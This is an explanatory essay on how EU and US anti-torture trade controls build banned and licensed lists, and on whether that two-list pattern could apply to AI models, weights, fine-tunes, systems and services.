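# Banned and licensed lists for AI: can the anti-torture trade rules be a model?

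## How trade control lists work, and what there is to list in AI

Anti-torture trade rules restrict cross-border sales of equipment that people could use to torture, execute or degrade others. The European Union (EU) mainly uses two lists. It bans trade in items that have no practical use except abuse, and it lets companies export items with both lawful and abusive uses only after an official approves the transaction. The EU's rules came into force in 2006. According to the Omega Research Foundation, a British group that studies the trade in police equipment, they were the first legally binding regional controls on tools of torture. Governments have recently begun to restrict particular artificial intelligence (AI) models and tools, and the two lists are one pattern they might follow.

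An official can judge a spiked baton by its construction, without knowing who wants to buy it, because a plain baton can do any lawful job a spiked one can and the spikes only add injury. Ordinary handcuffs have a lawful use, to hold a person during an arrest or transfer, but guards can also abuse them by locking them too tight or hanging a prisoner from them. The design doesn't show how a pair will be used, so an official worried about abuse has to look at the buyer.

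The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019) bans the export of items listed in Annex II, except to museums abroad for historical display. The current lists are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025), and they took effect on 20 August 2025, according to the UK government's *NTE 2025/24* (2025), a notice to exporters in Northern Ireland. Batons with metal spikes on the shaft are on Annex II. Ordinary handcuffs are on neither the banned list nor the licensed list. A pair counts as ordinary if it measures between 150 and 280 millimetres from outer edge to outer edge when locked, if each cuff closes to an inside circumference of 165 millimetres or less and opens to 200 or more, and if nobody has modified it to cause pain. A pair outside those limits counts as shackles, and the exporter needs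 a licence. The Omega Research Foundation wants the EU to license exports of handcuffs and police batons as well.

American export rules are stricter for spiked batons than for handcuffs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, requires a licence to send a spiked baton to any country, including Canada, and generally refuses it. A licence requirement can therefore work as a ban if the authority almost never grants the licence. For handcuffs, BIS requires a licence to every country except Canada. It generally considers those applications favourably, case by case, unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that someone will use the goods to violate human rights.

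Until November 1995, US export controls listed torture implements in the same entry as handcuffs, police helmets and shields, and exporters could ship all of them to NATO members, Australia, Japan and New Zealand without a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Foreign Policy Controls* (1995) moved "specially designed implements of torture" into a separate entry but left thumbcuffs with handcuffs. Thumbcuffs are now in the torture entry with thumbscrews, although the device itself has not changed.

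### Lists, licences and catch-all controls

A control list is an official list of items that companies may not trade, or may trade only with permission. Each entry in the EU's anti-torture lists pairs customs codes with a description. Customs officers can use the code to roughly identify an item, but they need the description to determine whether the entry covers it, because the same code includes both spiked batons, which are banned, and stun guns, which need a licence. To prevent evasion, a note in the lists also bars companies from exporting a listed component inside an unlisted product if the component is the product's principal element and a buyer could feasibly remove it.

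Some entries define items more by their purpose than by their shape. The American entry for torture implements names thumbscrews and spiked batons, but only as examples. In a reply to public comments in the Federal Register (2010), the US government's official journal, regulators explained that the deciding factor is whether the item is a specially designed implement of torture. Under export law, an item is "specially designed" if someone made it for the controlled function; merely being capable of that function is not enough. The entry therefore doesn't cover car batteries, even though a torturer can use one.

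An export licence is an authority's permission for a transaction in a listed item. In the EU, an individual licence covers one exporter and one recipient abroad. A global licence covers one exporter and a type of goods, with one or more named recipients, for one to three years. A general licence is open to any exporter that keeps to its conditions. It covers a third, narrower list of drugs that some countries use in lethal injections, when they are exported to destinations that have abolished the death penalty.

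Suppose a German company wants to sell leg cuffs to the prison service of a country outside the EU. It must first classify them. Cuffs that adjust to the ankle are on the licensed list, Annex III. Metal rings that do not adjust are leg irons, which are on the banned list, Annex II, so the company cannot sell them. If the cuffs adjust, the company applies for a licence from the authority in the country where it is established, which in Germany is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. It must give complete information on the destination, the end-user and the intended use, and the authority may also ask for an end-use statement.

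The officials then consider how the buyer is likely to behave. They check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical export in the past three years, and whether the cuffs might end up with someone else. They must take account of judgments by international courts and findings on torture by bodies of the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the EU. They may also consider reports from civil society organisations. If there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone might use the goods for torture or other ill-treatment, the authority must refuse the export, even if lawful use is more likely. The EU is stricter about two irritants used in pepper sprays. If the exporter gives too little information about the end-user and the use, the authority must treat the missing information as reasonable grounds for that belief.

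An authority that refuses a sale notifies the other member states and the Commission within 30 days, so a sister company in another member state cannot get the same sale approved without the authority there knowing about the refusal. Another member state may still approve an essentially identical sale, but it has to consult the one that refused and then explain its decision to all the others.

If the German officials approve, they issue a one-page form, usually valid for three to twelve months, with any conditions they think appropriate. The company presents it at customs, where officers subtract each shipment from the approved quantity. If the form is missing, they detain the goods and tell the exporter that it can apply for a licence. If it hasn't applied after six months, or the authority refuses the application, they dispose of the goods. The authority can suspend or revoke a licence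 later, but that does little about cuffs already in a foreign prison, so nearly all of its leverage comes before the goods cross the border.

Officials can list only items that somebody has thought of. A catch-all control partly fills this gap by requiring a licence for an unlisted item because of its expected use or user. According to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, an unlisted item may usually need a licence if it is going into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or if it has a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. A laboratory pump that no list mentions can therefore go to a brewery without a licence but needs one to go to a nerve-agent plant. The rule depends on what the exporter or the government knows about the customer. The EU's anti-torture regulation has no catch-all of this kind, so it does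 not restrict the export of a new device that fits no entry until the Commission amends the annexes.

### Common lists and the two senses of "dual-use"

When each state writes its own list, a buyer refused by one country can try another. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia, India and most EU members, exists partly to make this harder for buyers of weapons and of civilian technology with military uses. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War export control regime that ended in 1994. Its members agree on a common munitions list with 22 main entries and a common list of dual-use goods and technologies, which runs from special materials to aerospace. They make every decision by consensus, so a single member can block a change.

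The WTO describes Wassenaar decisions as politically binding, but they have no force at a border until each state writes the lists into its own law. Each state also decides alone on each licence. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the Commission updated the EU's dual-use list in September 2026 to match decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups had taken in 2025. The additions included chip-making equipment and some advanced computing circuits. The American controls on handcuffs and torture implements, by contrast, are not based on any multinational regime, as BIS notes in its regulations, and other countries may draw the line elsewhere, as some do with handcuffs.

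"Dual-use" has two senses. In the wide sense, an item is dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Export law uses the term more narrowly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) defines dual-use items as those with both civilian and military purposes, or those that can contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Leg cuffs are dual-use only in the wide sense. The European Union keeps goods that it already controls as dual-use items in the legal sense off its licensed anti-torture list, so that two licensing systems do not cover the same item. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.5.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025) explains the two anti-torture lists without using the term, contrasting goods that are "inherently abusive" with goods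 that can have legitimate uses.

An AI model that helps one person write a grant application and another write a blackmail letter is dual-use in the wide sense, but that alone does not bring it under any export law on dual-use items.

### The objects that a list could name

A list has to name things, and "AI" is not the name of one thing.

A model is a trained AI program that takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and computes an output. Most of its behaviour comes from training on examples, and little comes from rules written by a programmer. SIPRI divides model development into four stages: setting goals, collecting and preparing data, choosing a learning method, and training. The learning methods are mostly general-purpose and public. A model's capabilities are the things the finished model can do under some prompt, with some set of tools, or after further training. They can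 include things its developers never intended and have not found.

The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. They are stored as a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it as often as they like, and can run the model if they have enough computing power. The file's status in export law is unsettled. It might count as "software" or as "technology", which in this context means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. SIPRI reports that many states are unclear about how the international standards apply.

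A model's weights are open if the developer publishes them for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps them private. Anyone can run an open model on their own machines and change it without asking. Export controls generally exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which may well include published weights.

A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. The result may be a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file that works only with the original. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports, and a fraudster might fine-tune the same model on successful scam messages. The choice of data can therefore be evidence of purpose. SIPRI says of training data in general that the more people select and label it, the more it shows their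 intention.

An AI system is a usable product built around one or more models. It also includes an interface, standing instructions to the model, and often safeguards. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures against harmful use, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. Two companies can build very different systems on the same model, such as a homework tutor and a program that picks out faces in police camera footage of a crowd.

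Many people never hold any of these objects and use AI as a service over the internet. They send a request, and the provider runs the model on its own computers and returns an answer, without sending them the weights. The provider can refuse a request, record it or close an account, but a publisher of open weights can do none of this to someone who has downloaded the file. It is unclear what, if anything, a provider exports when it answers a customer abroad. The European Union's anti-torture regulation defines export as the departure of goods from the EU's customs territory, although it also controls technical assistance that a supplier gives electronically.

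A government would have to work out which of these objects, if any, could go on either list. For the banned list, it would have to find a model, a set of weights, a fine-tune, a system or a service with no legitimate use, and describe it well enough that developers could tell whether their own work is covered. For the licensed list, it would need an object that has legitimate uses but also a material risk of abuse, and a point before the transfer at which an official could examine the user. The result may differ between objects, even between a general model and a fine-tune made from it. Some objects may belong on neither list, like ordinary handcuffs in the EU.

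## The banned list in anti-torture law: "no practical use other than" torture

The EU's banned list began with Council Regulation 1236/2005, adopted in June 2005. Legislators amended the regulation several times, extending it from exports and imports to services such as brokering and advertising. In January 2019 the EU consolidated the amended law as Regulation 2019/125. Under Article 3, goods belong on Annex II, the banned list, if they have "no practical use other than for the purpose of" executing people, torturing them or subjecting them to other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

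The regulation takes its definition of torture from the UN's 1984 Convention against Torture. Torture is severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally for a purpose such as getting a confession, while an official takes part or at least acquiesces. Other ill-treatment also requires an official's involvement, but the pain need only reach a minimum level of severity. Pain that comes only from a lawful penalty does not count. The EU does not accept execution as a lawful penalty anywhere, so a gallows belongs on the list even if the buyer's law allows hanging.

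### What traders may not do

A dealer in Belgium who finds a buyer in one country outside the EU for thumbcuffs stored in another breaks the ban on brokering, even though the goods never enter the EU. Companies may not import Annex II goods, carry them through the EU to another destination, give foreign customers technical help with them, paid or unpaid, or train anyone abroad to use them. Nobody may show them at a trade fair in the EU unless the display does nothing to promote sales to foreign buyers. EU firms may not buy advertising space for them from anyone outside the EU, or sell it to anyone there.

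The ban does not cover trade between member states, because legislators assumed that those states had already outlawed torture and abolished the death penalty. Each member state also decides whether companies may make such goods. The regulation alone would not stop a factory in one member state from making thumbcuffs and selling them in another.

The ban has one exception, for museums. An authority may permit an export, import or transit if someone shows that a museum will use the goods only for public display, because of their historic significance. The museum must be permanent, non-profit and open to the public. The exception therefore does not cover a private collector, or a laboratory outside the EU that wants a shock belt to measure the injuries it causes.

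The most sensible reading of "no practical use" is no use in policing, custody or punishment, the work for which people make and buy this equipment. The phrase cannot mean no use of any kind, because displaying a thumbscrew in a museum is a practical use other than torture.

### How the entries leave lawful goods out

Some entries name items with only one use, such as "gallows, guillotines, and blades for guillotines". Most of the other items resemble lawful products, so the drafters added conditions to exclude those products. An automatic injection system is banned only if it is designed to execute people, and a note excludes medical equipment. A restraint chair is banned if it has shackles, but not if it has only straps or belts. The entry for the sjambok, a heavy whip of leather or plastic, excludes instruments traditionally used for herding animals. The entry for chemical sprayers fixed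 inside buildings excludes the fog machines that businesses install against burglars.

Whether an item has a practical use depends partly on how narrowly someone describes it. A whip has many uses, but hardly any remain if the description specifies barbs on its lashes. The drafters sometimes described items too broadly. One entry covers every whip with several lashes, including those people buy for consensual sex, which is a practical use and involves no official. On a literal reading of Article 3, whips with several lashes should therefore not be on the list.

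The headings inside Annex II also apply a different standard from Article 3, which covers equipment with no practical use other than torture. Thumbcuffs, shock belts and cage beds appear under a heading for goods "not suitable for use by law enforcement authorities to restrain human beings". That heading covers equipment that police ought not to use, even if it can restrain people.

### The nine entries added in 2025

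Delegated Regulation 2025/928 of May 2025 was the first change to the items on the two lists since 2016. According to the European Commission's *Anti-torture measures*, an official overview of the rules, it added nine categories of banned goods and six of controlled goods. The new banned entries are:

- gang chains, which hold several people together on a single chain
- leg irons, the non-adjustable ankle rings
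- hoods and blindfolds "solely designed for law enforcement purposes"
- weighted batons and weighted gloves
- lathis, which are flexible batons more than a metre long
- body armour with spikes or serrations
- sjamboks
- remote-controlled sprayers of irritant chemicals, fixed to a wall or ceiling indoors
- equipment and projectiles that release injurious amounts of riot control chemicals from drones or other aircraft

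The six controlled categories are leg cuffs, launchers for single rubber or plastic projectiles, multi-barrel launchers, ammunition with several projectiles, large-calibre irritant rounds, and foul-smelling chemicals for riot control.

The European Commission said it made the changes partly because new products had come onto the market and partly because of how police in some countries had used such equipment against peaceful protesters. It also wrote that the amendment prohibits goods with a "high risk" of causing pain so severe that it may amount to torture or ill-treatment. That standard is looser than Article 3, which requires that the goods have "no practical use other than" torture. A "material risk" of use for torture or ill-treatment is one of the criteria for the licensed list, so the Commission's explanation separates the two lists by level of risk rather than by whether the goods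 have another practical use. The Commission can amend the lists but not Article 3, so the new entries still have to meet the Article 3 test.

The Commission's most specific reason concerns gang chains. Until 2025 the EU licensed most of them and banned only those with bar fetters or weighted leg restraints. The chains themselves were no different when the rules changed. The Commission relied on the Nelson Mandela Rules, the UN's standards for the treatment of prisoners, which prohibit inherently degrading or painful restraints. It argued that such restraints serve no legitimate purpose that standard hand or leg restraints cannot achieve. This argument is about alternatives, and in making it the Commission conceded that gang chains do hold prisoners.

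The indoor sprayers also moved from the licensed list to the banned one. Legislators had already noted in the 2019 regulation that irritants can cause severe pain indoors in a way they do not in the open air.

The Albanian government (2025) drafted an entry-by-entry copy of both lists. The UK government has to apply the new entries in Northern Ireland, and in August 2025 it was still considering what to do in Great Britain.

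### Two meanings of "inherently abusive"

Officials and campaigners use the phrase "inherently abusive" for banned goods in two ways. In the functional sense, an item is inherently abusive if it has no practical use except to torture or ill-treat someone. Amnesty International's *Essential Elements of a Torture-Free Trade Treaty* (2022), written with Omega and a Harvard law clinic, defines the phrase this way. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) also applies "inherently abusive" and "no practical use other than" torture to the same goods, as if the two expressions were interchangeable.

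On the normative reading, an item is inherently abusive if every use of it is cruel, inhuman or degrading, whatever else it achieves. In a briefing on countries that want to join the EU, the Omega Research Foundation (2026) refers to equipment for which "any use would violate human rights".

The functional and normative readings give different results when a tool does an ordinary job in a degrading way. A guard who puts prisoners on a gang chain may only want to move them across a yard. That is a practical use, so the functional reading wouldn't ban the chain, but the normative reading still could, because chaining people together may be degrading whatever the guard intends. The EU's definition of ill-treatment brings the two readings slightly closer, since it requires pain of a certain severity but no cruel motive. A lawyer could argue that a guard who uses the chain is ill-treating the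 prisoners, and that the chain therefore has no other use. But this argument stretches the words "for the purpose of", and it works only if someone has already decided that the treatment is degrading.

Alice Jill Edwards, an independent expert who serves as UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, has worked out the normative reading in most detail. Her *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2023) names 20 types of equipment that she considers inherently cruel, inhuman or degrading. An item qualifies if its design inflicts pain, suffering or humiliation beyond what the prohibition on torture and ill-treatment permits, or if officials could achieve their purpose by less harmful means, in which case she deems the purpose illegitimate.

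The second ground is much wider than "no practical use". It applies only to equipment that has a purpose, and only when a less harmful alternative is available. Strictly, such equipment is not abusive by its nature, because it would stop qualifying if the alternative disappeared.

Edwards's report also shows that the UN's wording has changed. Earlier General Assembly resolutions called on states to prevent trade in equipment "specifically designed to inflict torture". From resolution 66/150 onwards, they referred to equipment with "no practical use other than" torture or ill-treatment. The older phrase depends on the maker's intent, which a maker could dispute by calling the product a restraint.

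In March 2021, the Council of Europe recommended that its 46 member states control trade in goods used for torture and the death penalty, and it listed those goods in appendices. The recommendation is not binding. Amnesty International treats these lists and the EU's as models for a treaty. In May 2022, a group of governmental experts set up by the UN Secretary-General recommended common international standards. According to the European Commission, the experts agreed that some parts of the EU's lists could be a starting point for discussion, but that states should also draw on other models. The experts also dealt with execution equipment separately from police equipment, while the EU and the Council of Europe put both under one set of rules.

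The EU's lists and Edwards's agree on the oldest entries and part company on newer weapons.

| Equipment | EU lists since August 2025 | Edwards's lists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbcuffs | Banned | Banned |
| Shock belts, sleeves and cuffs worn on the body | Banned | Banned |
| Weighted leg restraints | Banned | Banned |
| Spit hoods | Licensed | Banned |
| Stun guns, shock batons and shock shields | Licensed | Banned |
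| Ammunition with several rubber or plastic projectiles | Licensed | Banned |
| Multi-barrel launchers for such projectiles | Licensed | Banned |
| Irritant sprayers fixed indoors | Banned | Licensed |
| Equipment for spraying crowds from the air | Banned | Licensed |
| Ordinary handcuffs and plain batons | On neither list | Licensed |

The definition alone does not explain which items either list bans. Edwards is stricter on most of the disputed items, as her wider test would suggest, but the EU is stricter on the two kinds of sprayer. Two of the EU's choices are also hard to reconcile. It bans aerial equipment whose method of dispersal is "inherently inaccurate", but only licenses ammunition with several projectiles, which Edwards bans for the same reason, that nobody can aim every projectile.

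### Thumbcuffs, shock belts and weighted leg restraints

All three of these restraints are on both banned lists, and all three can hold or control a prisoner.

Thumbcuffs are small rigid cuffs that hold a person's thumbs close together. They restrict the hands, as handcuffs do, and American regulators once listed the two in the same entry. In *Category A Goods*, an annex that gives her reasons item by item, Edwards (2023) objects that thumbcuffs can damage nerves and fracture the fine bones of the hand, and that a detainee wearing them is less able to break a fall. Some models have a serrated inner edge that adds pain, and these could meet even a strict "no practical use" test. The EU also bans smooth thumbcuffs, and the reason there has to be that ordinary handcuffs do the same job with less injury.

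Shock belts, by contrast, have a practical use, because they can restrain people. An officer with a remote control can give the wearer a painful shock from a distance, and makers sell the same device as a vest, sleeve or cuff. Prisoners have worn them during court hearings, and The Citizen's *UN expert urges ban of ‘inherently cruel’ torture tools* lists shock bands on defendants among the items Edwards wants banned. A prison service could say that the belt protects the public in a courtroom and that officers rarely need to press the button. The EU's own entry names restraint as the purpose, describing devices designed "for restraining human beings by the administration of electric shocks".

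Even a belt that nobody activates controls the wearer through fear of the shock, which weakens the defence. Edwards counts that continuous threat among the harms, along with seizures, irregular heartbeat, loss of bladder control and accidental activation. She adds that a defendant who fears a shock may not get a fair trial. Shock belts are a good example of her first ground because they work through pain or the threat of it, and no change in the officer's behaviour would remove that.

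Weighted leg restraints are cuffs on a heavy chain, some weighing up to 8 kilograms. Ordinary leg cuffs already slow a prisoner who tries to run by shortening the stride, so the extra weight mostly adds strain and a greater risk of injury. *Human Rights Spotlight* (2024), published by EuroPris, an association of European prison services, cites Penal Reform International's view that weighted cuffs are designed to cause pain or humiliation. Comparing them with plain cuffs shows the problem almost as clearly as comparing a spiked baton with a plain one. It is less clear which restraints count as "weighted", because the EU defines ordinary handcuffs to the millimetre but sets no minimum weight for weighted leg restraints.

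None of the three meets the functional test if "practical use" includes any job a guard might want done. They belong on the list only if a use stops counting when a less harmful tool can do the same job, or when the pain is excessive in itself. In practice, the EU therefore applies something close to Edwards's test but calls it the functional test. It does so inconsistently, because it still licenses shock batons. A UN handbook that Edwards cites found "no tactical utility" in shock batons that another device could not provide, and the same reasoning moved gang chains to the banned list.

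### What would prove a practical use

Items on Annex II are banned however trustworthy the buyer is, so a seller who believes an item has a lawful use has to argue this when the Commission drafts the list, not in a particular sale. The regulation sets no standard of proof for that argument. It provides only for a group of national experts who can discuss, among other things, the nature and intended effect of goods, their availability abroad, and whether they were specifically designed or modified for torture or execution.

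Sales of a device are weak evidence that it has a practical use other than torture. Edwards found 51 companies in 15 states that made or promoted thumbcuffs between January 2018 and June 2023, and 196 companies in 38 states that made or promoted shock weapons for direct contact. Those numbers show demand, some of which certainly comes from police and prisons. But police and prison staff are also the officials most often accused of ill-treatment, so their buying a device does not show that they need it for lawful work. A state's assurance that its own law permits the device is weak evidence for the same reason. A brochure that calls the product a restraint is weaker still, because the seller wrote it.

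A convincing claim would show that ordinary equipment cannot safely do a specific task, and would include independent measurements of the injuries each tool causes. General statements about officer safety would not be enough. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that states should subject less-lethal weapons to strict independent testing. If a maker of thumbcuffs could show that they cause fewer injuries than handcuffs on people with very small wrists, for example, that would be a good reason to reconsider a total ban.

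The evidence on the other side varies in quality. Edwards relies mainly on descriptions of injuries and on the findings of UN committees, European prison inspectors and courts. These are good evidence that a device has hurt people and that competent bodies consider its use unlawful, but they are less useful for judging whether the substitute would work. For many items, Edwards states that the substitute would work without citing a trial that compared it with the device.

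Her case against spit hoods shows the difficulty. A spit hood covers the mouth to protect officers from saliva and blood, which is a legitimate aim. Edwards warns that a detainee could suffocate if officers use the hood incorrectly, leave it on too long or leave the detainee alone. But these are risks of misuse, which is her reason for putting other equipment on the controlled list. Her stronger argument is that hoods do not prevent disease and that officers could wear protective equipment themselves, though this depends on their having the equipment.

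Edwards's entry for millimetre-wave weapons is more speculative. These weapons heat the top layer of the skin with an invisible beam to make a crowd leave. She bans them because people have reported the pain as intolerable and the health effects are not yet fully known. Unknown effects justify caution, and perhaps a moratorium, but they cannot show that every use is cruel.

Makers of the goods that the EU banned in 2025 offered little public defence of them. The European Commission received six responses to its draft. Only one came from a company, and the Commission recorded that company's comments as concerning an item on the licensed list. This is only weak evidence that nobody had a lawful use to defend, since EU firms may have sold few or no lathis or leg irons.

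### The argument for an absolute ban

Supporters of a ban rely on roughly this argument, though they seldom set it out in steps:

1. International law forbids torture and other ill-treatment without exception.
2. A state's duty to prevent torture includes stopping trade in the tools for it.
3. Some tools have no lawful use.
4. For those tools, checking each buyer can only add mistakes.
5. A ban keeps some of the tools from abusers, or at least keeps companies from profiting by abuse.
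6. States should therefore ban trade in those tools outright.

Hardly any government disputes the prohibition of torture. According to Edwards, every UN member state is party to at least one treaty that prohibits or prevents it. Governments do disagree about executions, and the argument cannot justify a ban on gallows to a state that regards hanging as a lawful penalty. The UN's experts therefore had good reason to keep execution equipment separate.

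The claim that the ban on torture extends to trade in torture equipment is more open to challenge. In 2003 Theo van Boven, then Special Rapporteur, told states that their duty to prevent torture under Article 2 of the Convention includes stopping the production and trade of equipment specifically designed for it. An exporting state could reply that Article 2 obliges it to prevent torture only in territory under its jurisdiction, and that a shock belt sold abroad causes harm elsewhere. General Assembly resolutions support van Boven's reading, but they do not bind states.

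In *Trade in torture tools threatens detainees and protestors everywhere* (2024), Edwards wrote that in her view the 20 items are already illegal, but also that no global agreement governs the trade and companies are free to sell them. These statements are consistent if a police force breaks international law by using an item but the company that sold it breaks no law. On that reading, the treaty she wants would fill a gap in the law.

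The case for the ban depends mainly on the claim that some tools have no lawful use. A critic can accept that handcuffs are better than thumbcuffs and still deny that every use of thumbcuffs is cruel. An officer with no handcuffs might put thumbcuffs on a violent suspect for two minutes and injure nobody. The best reply is that the UN's code of conduct for police allows force only when strictly necessary and only to the extent that an officer's duty requires. If a gentler tool is at hand, the harsher one exceeds that limit. This reply is weaker for spit hoods but strong for thumbcuffs and weighted restraints, because almost every police force has ordinary cuffs or can buy them cheaply.

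Even if a tool has no lawful use, a government could require a licence and refuse every application, as the United States generally does for spiked batons. This leaves room for an unforeseen case, such as a laboratory that wants to test a shock belt. A ban is easier for exporters and customs officers to apply, and it prevents officials from making exceptions for valued customers. But a mistake in the list affects every transaction until someone amends the list. How much this matters depends on the item, and it matters very little for spiked batons because it is hard to imagine that banning them is a mistake.

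Finally, a ban may only move the business elsewhere. Edwards found more than 335 companies in 54 countries that made or promoted the equipment on her banned list, and 146 of those companies were in Asia. Torturers also use household objects, which she does not propose to restrict. But the EU's stated aims are both prevention and ensuring that European companies do not benefit from torture or executions. It can achieve the second aim even if the buyer finds another supplier, though people who care only about the number of victims will find that a much weaker reason for a ban.

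### The proposed treaty

The EU, Argentina and Mongolia launched the Alliance for Torture-Free Trade in September 2017, and the European Commission puts its membership at 64 countries. Members commit to controlling exports through their own laws. The Alliance called for a General Assembly resolution, which the Assembly adopted in June 2019. The resolution led to the expert group of 2022, which gave states two options, a binding treaty or non-binding standards. In January 2023 more than thirty civil society organisations signed a declaration in London calling for a treaty, and Edwards set out her proposal for one that August.

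The treaty Edwards proposes would go much further than the EU's regulation. States would ban the production and use of inherently cruel equipment as well as the trade in it, and would destroy their stocks. Edwards accepts that lists go out of date quickly and would be even harder for many governments to update together, so she proposes a clause under which states would also stop trade in an unlisted item if it is inherently cruel or if someone is about to use it for torture. The clause would cover new devices, but exporters could no longer tell from the list alone whether a sale is legal.

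The campaigners have also considered who should write the lists. The treaty could define the two kinds of equipment and leave each state to list the items, as the Arms Trade Treaty does for weapons, or it could contain the lists, as the convention on trade in endangered species does. Amnesty International points out that annexed lists would avoid inconsistencies between countries. Such inconsistencies are a serious concern because "inherently abusive" is ambiguous. A government that took the functional reading literally could leave thumbcuffs and shock belts off its national list and still say that it was complying.

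The treaty still appears to be a proposal at the end of 2026. In the Omega Research Foundation's *European Union Significantly Strengthens Region-Wide Efforts to End the Torture Trade* (2025), a consortium of six anti-torture organisations asked the EU to press for a UN-mandated process to establish one. So states had not yet agreed to negotiate in July 2025, and finishing a treaty within seventeen months would be unusually fast. Regional work was further along. The Council of Europe was reviewing its 2021 guidance in order to strengthen it, and members of the African Union were discussing their own measures.

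## The licensed list in anti-torture law, and how well the two lists work

Under the European Union's 2019 regulation, an item can qualify for Annex III, the licensed list, if police and prisons are its main users or if its design creates a material risk that someone will use it for torture or other ill-treatment. Most of the list covers restraints such as shackles and spit hoods, weapons such as stun guns and shock batons, and irritant chemicals with the equipment that sprays them.

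As with the banned list, the drafters had to keep ordinary products out. The irritants in pepper spray are also food ingredients, so the entry for mixtures covers only those containing at least 0.3 per cent of the irritant. It does not cover sauces, soups or seasonings unless the irritant is their only flavouring. A traveller may carry a can of pepper spray for personal protection without a licence, and so may member states' police and soldiers on EU or UN peacekeeping missions.

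Annex III also leaves out firearms and military goods, which come under other EU laws, as do items legally defined as dual-use. An irritant sprayer on the EU's military list therefore goes through arms-export licensing, which uses different criteria. Its export isn't counted in the anti-torture statistics, so they are an incomplete record of the crowd-control equipment that leaves the EU.

### Who decides, and about whom

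Each government chooses which office decides on its exporters' applications. The 2019 regulation lists the export control office for Germany, the customs service for France, the interior ministry's police department for Finland and the police for Lithuania. A police official may know more than a customs official about what a shock baton does, but may also be more willing to trust a foreign police force.

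All of them apply the same test for refusal, which is whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone might use the goods for ill-treatment. The test covers private users as well as officials, and it includes court-ordered floggings. For a global licence, the authority also considers whether the exporter has adequate internal procedures for following the rules.

Makers of the two pepper-spray irritants face looser rules. They may sell to a foreign wholesaler without naming the final users, and the authority then examines the contracts between maker and wholesaler instead of the users' records.

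Brokers and suppliers of technical help also need a licence for Annex III goods. They don't need one to pass on information already in the public domain, or to give a licensed buyer the minimum help needed to install and maintain the equipment. A haulier carrying someone else's shock batons across the EU breaks the regulation only if it knows that somebody intends to use them for torture.

### Execution drugs and the general licence

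A drug can go on Annex IV only if a country that keeps the death penalty has used it in an execution or approved it for one. The 2019 list names four barbiturates (amobarbital, pentobarbital, secobarbital and thiopental) and their sodium salts, and also covers similar barbiturates that it does not name. Doctors use these drugs for anaesthesia and sedation, and under the regulation the controls should not prevent exports for treatment. The test for refusing an export is the same as for police equipment, except that it concerns executions rather than torture.

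Under the general licence, exporters can skip the application only if the destination country has abolished the death penalty for all crimes and confirmed this in a treaty. A country outside the Council of Europe must have ratified without reservation the UN's protocol on abolishing the death penalty, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

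The general licence moves some of the official's work to the exporter. The exporter's contract must require the buyer to ask permission before supplying the drugs to police or prisons in a country with the death penalty, or re-exporting them there. A manufacturer that sells through a wholesaler must make the wholesaler put similar terms in its own contracts, so that later buyers are bound too. The exporter must also notify its authority within 30 days of first using the licence. There is no general licence for Annex III goods, so a company has to apply for a licence even to send leg cuffs to Switzerland.

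### What happened to American execution drugs

American states lost their normal supply of barbiturates for executions, but they lost most of it before the EU's control. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American manufacturer of thiopental, stopped making it. The company had planned to produce the drug in Italy, and Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. In July 2011 Lundbeck, the Danish company that supplied pentobarbital to the American market, began refusing orders from prisons in states that executed people by injection. The EU added the barbiturates to its controls that December.

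The EU's licence requirement therefore cannot have caused Lundbeck's or Hospira's decision. Lundbeck's is the clearer case of a manufacturer's own refusal, though campaigners had pressed the company for months. Hospira made a commercial decision under pressure from a government. The EU regulation records that exporters objected to being associated with executions, so the law was partly a response to companies that already wanted to stop.

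The law adds to these refusals by binding sellers who have no objection to executions, such as a small wholesaler looking for a profitable order, and by making the contract terms compulsory for anyone who uses the general licence. The prospect of a listing can also influence a government that wants to keep its hospitals supplied. In October 2013 the governor of Missouri called off an execution that would have used propofol, an anaesthetic that American hospitals got mostly from Europe. Doctors had warned that the EU might respond by restricting exports of it. The manufacturer also objected, but its objection alone would not have threatened every hospital's supply.

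The European Commission's *Annexes to the Report from the Commission* (2025) show neither a licence nor a refusal for exports of Annex IV drugs to the United States in 2024. Apparently no exporter took an application as far as a decision. Companies may have stayed away because of the law or because of their own policies, and the figures fit both explanations.

Companies probably cut off the supply of execution drugs in 2011, and the EU's control probably made it harder for another European seller to restore it. Neither ended executions. Several states turned to pharmacies that mix pentobarbital to order, others to midazolam, a sedative that is not a barbiturate, and in January 2024 Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas. The restrictions caused delay and expense, and they kept European companies from supplying drugs for executions, which is one of the regulation's stated aims.

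### How an item gets onto a list

The Commission can amend the lists by a delegated act, a type of secondary law that it adopts after consulting national experts. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within two months, a period that either can extend by another two months.

A member state can also ask for an addition. It must describe the item's design, list "all the purposes" it can be used for, and identify the rules that police would break by using it. The Commission has 20 weeks to begin the procedure or explain why it will not. If it finds the request incomplete, it has up to three months to ask for more information, and the 20 weeks restart when the answer arrives. The Commission partly depends on these requests because it does not buy police equipment and may not know what is on the market.

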